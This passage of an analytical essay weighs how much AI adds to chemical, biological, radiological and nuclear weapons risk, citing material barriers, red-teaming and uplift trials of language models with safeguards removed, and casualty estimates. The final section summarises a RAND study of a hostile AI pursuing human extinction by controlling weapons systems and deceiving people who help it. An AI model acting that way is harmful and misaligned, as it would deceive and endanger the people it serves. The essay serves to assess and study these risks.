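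This is a problem for the simple version of the material-barrier argument. If a weapon depends on expertise, AI makes it easier to build only if AI can provide the right sort of expertise. *AI and Cheap Weapons* discusses Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, yet its biological weapons failed and its sarin was impure. The essay attributes these failures to poor understanding and claims that technical help would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That claim is too strong. A good adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, but advice alone does not give people practical skill, and one group's failures cannot show how much each kind of knowledge mattered. Tests of what people can do with AI help are better evidence on this point.

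### What the barrier does to speed and to the chance of success

Two examples show how the argument works. All the numbers in them are invented.

Take two weapons programmes that would each last ten years without AI. Knowledge work, such as reading, calculating and designing, makes up 20% of one programme and 80% of the other. The rest is physical work, such as building plants and producing material. AI makes the knowledge work ten times faster and leaves the physical work as it was. The overall gain is:

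speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of physical work + share of knowledge work ÷ 10)

The programme with 20% knowledge work speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22, and finishes in 8.2 years. The programme with 80% knowledge work speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or 3.57, and finishes in 2.8 years. Better AI would not close the gap, because even if the knowledge work took no time, the mostly physical programme would run only 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI, while the other would run five times as fast. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law.

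The calculation assumes that the tasks are done one after another. In a real nuclear programme, designers could work on the weapon while builders put up the enrichment plant. If the plant took longer than the design, designing faster would not finish the weapon any sooner. But running a plant involves a lot of diagnosis and calculation, so the share of knowledge work may be larger than it looks from outside.

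In the other example, the chance of success is again the product of the chances of completing each step, here only knowledge and material. AI raises the chance of completing the knowledge step from 0.05 to 0.5. One actor has a 0.001 chance of getting the material, and the other has a 0.3 chance.

| | Material step 0.001 | Material step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total without AI (knowledge step 0.05) | 0.00005 | 0.015 |
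| Total with AI (knowledge step 0.5) | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| Relative increase | 10 times | 10 times |
| Added chance of success | 0.00045 | 0.135 |

AI makes both actors ten times as likely to succeed, but the absolute increase in probability is 300 times larger for the actor who can probably get the material. The difficulty of getting material therefore limits the absolute risk without changing the relative uplift.

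Even if AI made a terrorist bomb ten times as likely, the danger could still be very small, which people who discuss AI and nuclear weapons often miss. The difficulty of getting fissile material is a reason to worry less about a high score on a test of nuclear knowledge, but the results might still look as alarming as those of a biological test, because the test measures only knowledge.

Under the expected-harm formula, the weapon with the harder material step would have to do 300 times as much damage to add the same expected harm, assuming both actors made the same number of attempts.

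### Whether AI leaves the material step unchanged

Both examples assume that AI doesn't help with the physical work. That assumption matters a lot, because a material step of 0.001 could in principle improve a thousandfold. If AI also raised that step to 0.01, the total would be 0.005, a hundred times the total without AI.

The assumption matters less for a state that already has enrichment plants or a supply of plutonium, because it has mostly overcome the material barrier without AI. If its chance of completing the material step is 0.9, the same improvement in knowledge raises its overall chance of success from 0.045 to 0.45. The argument is strongest for terrorist groups and countries with no nuclear industry.

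Those actors might try to steal the material instead of making it. OTA noted that buying fissile material on the black market could be many times cheaper than producing it, so a successful theft would remove the most expensive part of the programme. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, examines whether AI could make theft easier. The Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which also published Bajema and Zarka's study. The experts agreed that access to material, more than dangerous knowledge, is the main bottleneck. They also saw three general ways AI might ease this bottleneck: piecing together public information about facilities, helping to plan an attack, and deceiving staff.

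The Frontier Model Forum calls these findings preliminary and describes the three routes as theoretical. A thief would have to get past several independent layers of protection at a nuclear site, and these are strictest for material that could go into a weapon. Still, the workshops show that obtaining material also involves information, since guards and fences work partly because outsiders don't know enough about them. The Forum suggests that strengthening the sites may be more useful than testing AI models for nuclear knowledge. This makes sense, because stronger protection would also work against thieves who don't use AI.

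Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI, combined with new manufacturing methods, could also make it easier to produce fissile material. Bajema and Zarka similarly write that AI, robotics and 3D printing together might shorten a nuclear programme and reduce the space it needs. Yet they conclude that AI does not significantly lower the cost or risk, which is consistent with their warning only if they mean that AI does not do so yet.

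Automated laboratories may also lower the physical obstacles to biological and chemical weapons. OPCW describes two kinds. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the company's site carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. Both could reduce the need for hands-on skill, the obstacle that language models are least able to remove. OPCW says self-driving and other automated laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research settings, but it expects them to spread as commercial equipment improves.

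Bajema and Zarka are more sceptical. They found that automation tends to create a need for new practical skills, and that automated chemistry lags behind automated biology because the reactions are complex and the safety requirements are strict. Staff at a cloud laboratory can also check who a customer is and refuse the work. The OPCW suggests such identity checks for companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. Some of these companies now do little or no checking.

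Dropping the assumption therefore weakens the barriers around all three kinds of weapon, though probably not equally. Automated laboratories are already commercial products, and businesses have a strong incentive to make them cheaper and easier to use. Enrichment plants have a much smaller market, and nuclear sites have guards. For a small group with no nuclear material, AI is likely to weaken the skill barrier in biology and chemistry well before it does much to weaken the material barrier around a nuclear weapon.

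## What tests of AI models have shown for each weapon type

AI companies and outside researchers can test directly whether AI is weakening the skill barrier, and they have tested this much more often for biology than for chemistry or nuclear weapons. Their tests take four forms. In a benchmark, a model answers a fixed set of questions, and researchers compare its score with human experts' scores. In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. The other two forms measure uplift itself by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Participants in a planning trial write a plan, while those in a laboratory trial do practical work with harmless stand-ins.

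In biology, the measured effect of AI shrinks as tests get closer to real laboratory work. Models do extremely well on benchmarks and help people write better plans, but mid-2025 models made little measurable difference in the largest public laboratory trial.

### Biology on paper

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built it, says its 322 questions cover fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, with a focus on why experiments fail. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of such experts, according to METR (2026). By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting scores of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. These models all score so far above the expert average, and so close together, that the test no longer helps much in telling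 which of them is more dangerous.

People who use a model do not necessarily do as well as the model would alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, slightly above the expert average, while those with only the internet averaged 5.1%. The paper's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

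Planning trials gave very different results in 2023 and 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. In a similar study of GPT-4, published in January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students and found small gains that were not statistically significant. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and neither study is evidence of what current models can do.

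In trials Anthropic ran in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the internet-only group. (An LLM is a large language model.) Gupta and colleagues report in a survey of earlier studies that participants with Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well as the internet-only group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 performed 1.70 times as well.

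The 2.53 is a ratio of performance on a planning exercise. It doesn't mean an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because a much better plan can still fail if one step is wrong. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Even so, because of the result, the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution.

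The disagreement over baselines affects these trials too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial of Beam, a model that anyone can download and modify. Reflection compared people using Beam with people using another open model and found no statistically significant difference. This result bears on whether releasing Beam added to the risk from models already available. It doesn't show that either model is harmless, since both could have helped a great deal.

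### Biology in the laboratory

Until 2025, laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

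The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, though it was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

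Hong and colleagues then looked for smaller signs of progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step but one. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

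So few people finished that the completion rates, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, are consistent with anything from a large reduction to an increase of about 2.6 times. They therefore don't show that AI has no effect. If AI had truly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would miss that effect more often than it detected it, by a standard calculation. Hong and colleagues can rule out a dramatic effect with some confidence, such as a tenfold rise in the share of novices who finish, at least with those models and in that setting.

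The trial also tested older models. It took place more than a year ago, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released much stronger ones since. GovAI's essay on running the trial, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), proposes a new trial every six months, because long studies fit badly with commercial release schedules. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. Volunteers get a free laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. But they also go home after four hours and have less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm.

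### Whether tacit knowledge is overrated

The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) rejects the argument that the need for tacit knowledge limits how much AI adds to biological risk, and warns that safety assessments built on this argument create a false sense of security. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that comes from doing and that written instructions convey poorly. People who doubt that AI adds much to biological risk often argue that a model can describe a technique but cannot give a beginner this skill.

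They first study a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, along with past efforts to write down how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these they identify what helps a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put it into words. They then question three models from 2024 about a test case, recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

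The first part shows that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier, and other evidence supports this. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may matter less than many believe. Similarly, five beginners in Active Site's trial completed the core sequence in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI. That is a small share, but an attacker needs only one capable person.

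The second part of the argument is weaker. Accurate instructions help only if the user can get them, recognise them and carry them out. Unlike a novice, Brent and McKelvey know what a correct answer looks like. If models from 2024 could already guide motivated users through such work, the better models of mid-2025 should have produced a clear gain in Active Site's trial, but they did not. The trial's results appeared seven weeks after the RAND paper and are the closest thing to an experimental test of its argument. Brent and McKelvey could answer that student volunteers are a poor substitute for the motivated user they have in mind.

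The trial also supports the tacit-knowledge view less than it first seems to. Molecular cloning was one of the tasks AI users struggled with most, and in the chat records for that task, models gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. These are factual errors that a better model can correct, and they have little to do with manual skill. However, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people wanted to watch someone do the work. Part of what held the novices back in 2025 may therefore disappear as models improve, but nobody will know how much until someone repeats the trial.

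*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, similarly concludes that the evidence on laboratory uplift is mixed and that AI may help novices considerably more with digital analysis than with physical work.

### Help for experts and the newest models

Trials with novices cannot show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help them sooner. GovAI's essay calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now but acknowledges they will be much harder to design. For now, most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests.

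For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Biologists gave it a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No specialist has yet given any model a 4, which represents the level of a world-leading expert. The specialists found Mythos 5.1 reliable for reviewing literature, but it rarely produced new ideas, some of its figures turned out to be guesses, and its initial plans were too optimistic. Users who knew enough to challenge these errors usually caught them, while less knowledgeable users carried them forward. This fits Bajema and Zarka's view that AI accelerates the work of people who already have skills.

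Anthropic also ran an exercise on a beneficial task, protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. All the teams had AI, but some included plant-disease specialists and others had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can help a trained scientist work outside their own field. The exercise did not measure how much AI helped, because no team worked without it.

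The November tests of Mythos 5.2 had similar results. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the company's upper biological threshold, but he objects that Anthropic never states what score would have reached it. This is a serious weakness because, without a score set in advance, a company can always find a reason to call the results too low.

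In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the upper threshold, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It also judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed.

### One trial across all four threats

Most of these studies cover a single field, with their own participants and scoring, so a reader cannot compare a biological result with a nuclear one. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to solve this by testing one unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They collected plans from 527 non-experts. In each field, some people planned with only the internet, some had AI from the start, and some planned without AI on the first day and revised their plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing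 which ones involved AI.

The team set a demanding rule for "material uplift". On at least one measure, AI had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale, and both improvements had to be statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

| Scenario | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate that the plan would reach delivery | Material uplift |
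|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Only the radiological scenario met the rule. This differs from the usual ranking, which puts biology first, but radiological devices are simpler than the other weapons, so a novice has fewer steps to get wrong. They are also the least lethal of the four. In the expected-harm formula, AI therefore raised the chance of success most for the weapon that would do the least harm. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a second round of tests found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

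The nuclear row comes from a scenario in which participants played a black-market smuggler with a budget of $75,000 and planned how to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border. Nobody planned to make a nuclear weapon, so the result is not evidence about uranium enrichment or weapon design. It does bear on the worry raised at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops that AI might make fissile material easier to steal. For novices using this model, Gupta and colleagues found no such effect large enough to meet their rule.

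The experts judged only what people had written and could not know which plans would have worked. Each group had only about 45 people, and such a strict rule makes false alarms rare but misses some real effects. "No" in the last column means that the team did not find a large and consistent improvement, though smaller ones may exist.

### Chemistry and its stand-in

Published tests of chemical uplift are few and small. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports ratings from three chemists. Two found the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third considered it a very weak assistant and rated it 0. Three ratings this far apart gave the company little evidence of how much the model would help a chemical weapons programme. All five automated tests of the model concerned biology. Anthropic's April report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, also covered biology more than chemistry.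 Its table of contents lists two uplift trials in biology and one general section on chemical risk.

OpenAI has also tested biological and chemical risks together. For its *o1 System Card* (2024), specialists in biosecurity and chemistry explored whether o1 could help design new threats. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios as medium risk and 12 as low. They found that the model was good at summarising published work but did not help significantly more than existing resources in designing a new and feasible threat. OpenAI did not publish separate totals for chemical and biological scenarios, so the result does not show the level of chemical risk on its own.

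Developers concentrate on biology partly because of the severity of the potential harm, according to OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's two reasons are that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the material barriers. Both are good reasons to test biology first, but they don't suggest that a model's score on biological tests predicts its score on chemical tests.

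Gupta and colleagues' trial suggests that a model's biological results may not indicate its chemical risk. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of AI-assisted chemical plans but only 19% of biological ones. A company that looked only at the biological result would have badly underestimated how well the same model explains chemistry. The better explanations did not lead to material uplift, though chemical plans that people revised with AI did improve on practical matters such as avoiding the police. Using biology as the indicator for both saves effort, but chemical risk needs its own trials.

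### Nuclear tests and the problem of secrecy

The nine nuclear and radiological specialists who examined o1 held 42 conversations with the model. OpenAI reports that they rated 32 of these low risk and 10 medium. Four conversations were first rated high, but other experts reviewed them and lowered the rating. The public version of o1 refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating, and OpenAI gave it a final rating of low.

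OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to proliferation, and o1 did 20% better on it than the older GPT-4o. The other had 87 harder questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70%. Judging by test scores alone, models' nuclear knowledge was improving in much the same way as their biological knowledge.

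Expert ratings of a single model allow a rough comparison between weapon types. Specialists rated about 65% of the chemical and biological scenarios as medium risk, compared with 24% of the nuclear and radiological conversations, which agrees with the usual ranking. But different people asked different questions in the two exercises, and neither had a control group, so the gap could come from the testers and their questions as much as from the model.

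A larger problem is that OpenAI used no classified information, and it warned that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a full evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy. Biology also has dangerous information, but researchers can publish a benchmark score without revealing the questions, and they can practise on harmless viruses. In nuclear weapons work, a specialist with clearance could disclose a secret just by telling the company that an answer is right.

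Anthropic leaves all testing of its models for nuclear risk to the US government, according to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, tests the models and gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish.

The public record on nuclear uplift consists largely of expert opinion about an old model, scores on unclassified questions, and a trial about smuggling. None of this shows a large effect, but it does not rule one out either. To do that, researchers would have to test the steps that matter, with people like those who might attempt them, and with enough participants to detect the effect. The laboratory trial in biology met the first condition fairly well but fell short on the other two. The published nuclear tests did not meet the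 first condition because they left out the classified steps, and none of them involved the state engineers who could make the most use of an AI system's help.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied its High safeguards for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4. OpenAI knew less about nuclear risk but set no threshold for it, so its lower ranking of that risk must rest on the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, not on test results.

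## How many people each weapon can kill

The difficulty of obtaining fissile material limits an attacker's chance of success, but expected harm also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. For most weapons, killing more people takes more weapons or more material. A contagious disease is the exception, because infected people spread it without further help from the attacker.

### A single nuclear explosion

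The blast from an explosion expands through a volume of air. The distance at which it can knock down a building therefore grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield, the energy it releases, and the area within that distance grows with the square of the distance:

area destroyed by blast ∝ yield^(2/3)

A weapon with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 (10^(2/3)) times the area. A crude device that reached only a tenth of its intended yield would still destroy about 22% of the intended area. Ten weapons of 100 kilotons (each equal to 100,000 tons of TNT) would destroy more than twice the area of a single 1,000-kiloton weapon, so the area an arsenal can destroy depends on the number of weapons as well as their total yield.

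This rule describes blast alone. The area exposed to dangerous heat grows somewhat faster with yield, and radiation goes on killing people for weeks.

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Estimates of the deaths it caused by the end of 1945 run from about 70,000 to 140,000, partly because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the city that day. The same bomb might kill more people in a modern city. In a scenario that climate researchers often use, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of this size over each other's cities and kill 27 million people directly, an average of 270,000 per weapon. A terrorist device in a crowded district might kill a similar number, or far fewer if it partly failed.

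### War between nuclear states

The number of people a nuclear war would kill depends on how many weapons the two sides use, and perhaps even more on what happens to the world's food supply afterwards. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) warned in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* that even 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would threaten people worldwide. Black smoke from burning cities can block sunlight for years if it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. According to the literature review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the resulting cooling would begin within weeks and be greatest two to three years after the war.

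The research group behind much of this work published its latest summary, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026), in August. The group reports that 5 million tonnes of smoke, the amount it expects from a small India–Pakistan war, would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. That is far more than any natural loss on record. The group estimates that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people in smaller nuclear wars, and that about 6 billion would die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of smoke. In the scenario for that larger war, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons would kill 360 million people directly, so famine would account for more than 90% of deaths.

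The figure of 6 billion depends on harsh assumptions about food: international trade stops, stored food runs out within months, and each country feeds as many people as it can while everyone else starves. The calculation leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and other ways farmers might adapt, but also wrecked transport and shortages of fertiliser, seeds and labour. Robock and colleagues think that, overall, their models probably understate the damage.

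The main dispute is over how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modeled the India–Pakistan scenario from the fireball to the global climate. They found limited, short-lived cooling and no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this study with an earlier one that predicted a nuclear winter, and attributes their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each team expected.

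Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, produced an intermediate result in 2020 with *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. According to ZME Science, the team found that global temperatures would fall by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but hardly at all if only suburbs did.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' employers help explain the split. University researchers have mostly predicted severe effects, while researchers at weapons laboratories, which have a stake in a strategy that includes striking first, have mostly doubted them. The Livermore result does not fit this pattern well, and knowing who paid for a study does not tell us how high smoke rises. Critics of the Los Alamos study have a better objection. It modelled a dry plume, but moisture condensing in a real plume would release heat and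 carry the smoke higher.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, found that uncertainty builds at every step, from the choice of targets to the response of food markets. Fuel and fire behaviour in modern cities are especially poorly understood. The review did no new modelling and gave no death toll. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The estimate of 6 billion deaths assumes more than twice that number, and more than the roughly 4,000 that all nuclear states had deployed in January 2026, though they hold thousands more in storage. Billions of famine deaths are therefore a real possibility after a very large war, but the evidence does not support treating them as the expected result. A UN panel is expected to publish a new assessment in 2027.

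Other long-term effects look much smaller. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that ozone damage after a regional war could cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over the following century.

A new nuclear state could eventually cause harm on the scale of these wars. India and Pakistan both built nuclear weapons after countries had agreed a treaty to stop their spread, and a war between the two is now the standard example of a regional conflict that could cause famine elsewhere.

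### Chemical weapons and diseases that do not spread

Chemical weapons have killed far fewer people than their reputation suggests. Armies in the First World War released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed roughly 90,000 people, fewer than one per tonne. Wind dispersed much of the gas, and soldiers soon had masks. Unprotected civilians are more vulnerable. When Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons in 1988, they killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, however, killed just over a dozen.

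In each case, the amount released limited the harm. Doubling the amount could at most roughly double the deaths, and would usually increase them by less, because some of the extra agent would blow away or reach people already exposed.

The same limit applies to anthrax and other non-contagious biological agents, because they infect only people who come into contact with the agent itself. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. An accidental release from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66.

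Such a limit can still be very high. Government studies have estimated that anthrax spread efficiently over a large city could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. No attacker has come close to killing that many, and a group that tried would face the production and dispersal problems that make large attacks hard. But these estimates are a reason to take non-contagious agents seriously as well as contagious ones.

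### How an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody had immunity and everyone behaved as usual. An outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1 it can grow until too few people are left to infect.

A short equation gives the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the end. Over the whole epidemic, each person has on average R0 × z contacts that would pass on the infection. If these contacts happen at random, the chance of avoiding all of them is exp(−R0·z). The people who avoid infection make up 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z must equal that chance, which gives:

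z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and correct it. For R0 = 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 1 − exp(−1.6), or 0.798. Putting 0.798 back in gives 0.797, and further rounds barely change it, so about 80% of people catch the disease. In a world of 8 billion, that means about 6.4 billion infections. If 1% of infected people die, there are about 64 million deaths.

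| R0 | Share infected by the end | Deaths among 8 billion people at 1% fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 25 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 47 million |
| 2 | 80% | 64 million |
| 3 | 94% | 75 million |

Deaths rise in direct proportion to the fatality rate, but much more slowly with R0 once R0 is well above 1. An error in the fatality rate therefore usually changes the estimated number of deaths more than an error in R0 does.

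The equation describes a population that does nothing to protect itself, but people stay at home when those around them fall ill, and governments close schools and borders. Even temporary measures can save many lives. With an R0 of 2, infections start to fall once half the population is immune, but so many people are ill by then that the epidemic continues until 80% have been infected. If people slowed the epidemic enough for it to end near the halfway point, about 40 million would die instead of 64 million, even without a vaccine.

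Vaccines could reduce the toll much further if they arrived in time, and so could immunity from earlier spread of the same disease or a similar one. If half the population were already immune, each case would infect only one other person on average, and no large epidemic would follow. The equation also assumes that everyone mixes equally, which tends to exaggerate the final total. But the toll could also be higher than the equation predicts, because immunity can fade and overwhelmed hospitals can raise the fatality rate.

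COVID-19 gives a sense of how much this matters. Its original strain had an R0 above 2 and killed somewhat under 1% of the people it infected. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, far fewer than 64 million.

Righetti also uses much lower figures for a virus released by an individual or small group. His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if the virus causes an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and he expects only about one release in five to cause one. Multiplying the central figures gives an average of 500,000 deaths per release, about twice the toll of each weapon in the India–Pakistan scenario. On these numbers, a released virus and a nuclear explosion in a large city cause similar harm on average, but most virus releases would fail while a few might kill millions.

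### Self-replication and the attacker's resources

The final-size equation does not include the amount of material the attacker releases. This is the main reason many people who study catastrophic risk rank biological risk first. A nuclear or chemical attacker needs more fissile material or more agent to do more harm, whereas a contagious disease multiplies in the people it infects. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes bioweapons as the new destructive technology of most concern, because pathogens replicate and spread, often before anyone notices. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI could make pathogens deadlier and more transmissible while reducing the skill an attacker needs.

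If the argument is right, an individual who managed to start an epidemic could do as much harm as a government. Even help that raised a novice's chance of success only slightly would then be worth worrying about. The same small increase would matter less for a chemical weapon, because a novice could make only a little of it. The attacker's resources still matter before an outbreak, since they affect whether the attacker can produce a working agent and release it without being caught.

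Biological weapons can spread uncontrollably and infect the people who use them. Japanese forces spread plague and cholera in eastern China in 1942, and by some accounts more than 1,700 of their own soldiers died after entering the contaminated area. This risk gives governments with populations to protect, and movements that want to win supporters, good reason to avoid such weapons. It reduces the number of attempts but not the harm a successful one would cause. It would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing smallpox as a weapon.

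Sceptics also point out that a deliberate pandemic has no clear precedent. The nearest case is probably an influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, after about two decades without known human cases, and spread around the world. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, people have already started a pandemic by accident, which makes a deliberate one easier to imagine but is little evidence of how often anyone would try to start one.

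A third, biological difficulty is that high transmissibility and high lethality are usually hard to combine, because people who are very sick or dying tend to have less contact with others. Smallpox was an exception, killing about 30% of the people who caught its common form while still spreading easily from person to person. Health workers eradicated it with vaccination and careful tracing of cases, which shows that such a disease can be stopped. It is uncertain whether anyone could engineer a worse combination, because altered organisms are unpredictable.

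These objections make the worst outcomes less likely, but the harm is still not tied to the attacker's resources. The case for putting biology first therefore depends heavily on rare, extreme events, which are the hardest to estimate.

### Could either weapon cause human extinction?

In 2025 a small team at RAND examined the most extreme outcome of all. They asked whether an AI system that set out to kill every human could succeed, using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They began from the hypothesis that no scenario would prove AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

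The team concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the roughly 12,000 in existence. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive the nuclear winter and could eventually rebuild the population.

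RAND considered human extinction from pathogens plausible but very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they realised what was happening.

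For any of these routes, the AI system would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Because the study considers a hostile, highly capable AI system, its findings do not apply directly to a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice. Critics add that such a system could take control of the world without killing everyone first, and that extinction could follow later by any means. The physical comparison is still useful. A very large nuclear war is the better-studied route to billions of deaths, but pathogens are the more plausible way to kill everyone.

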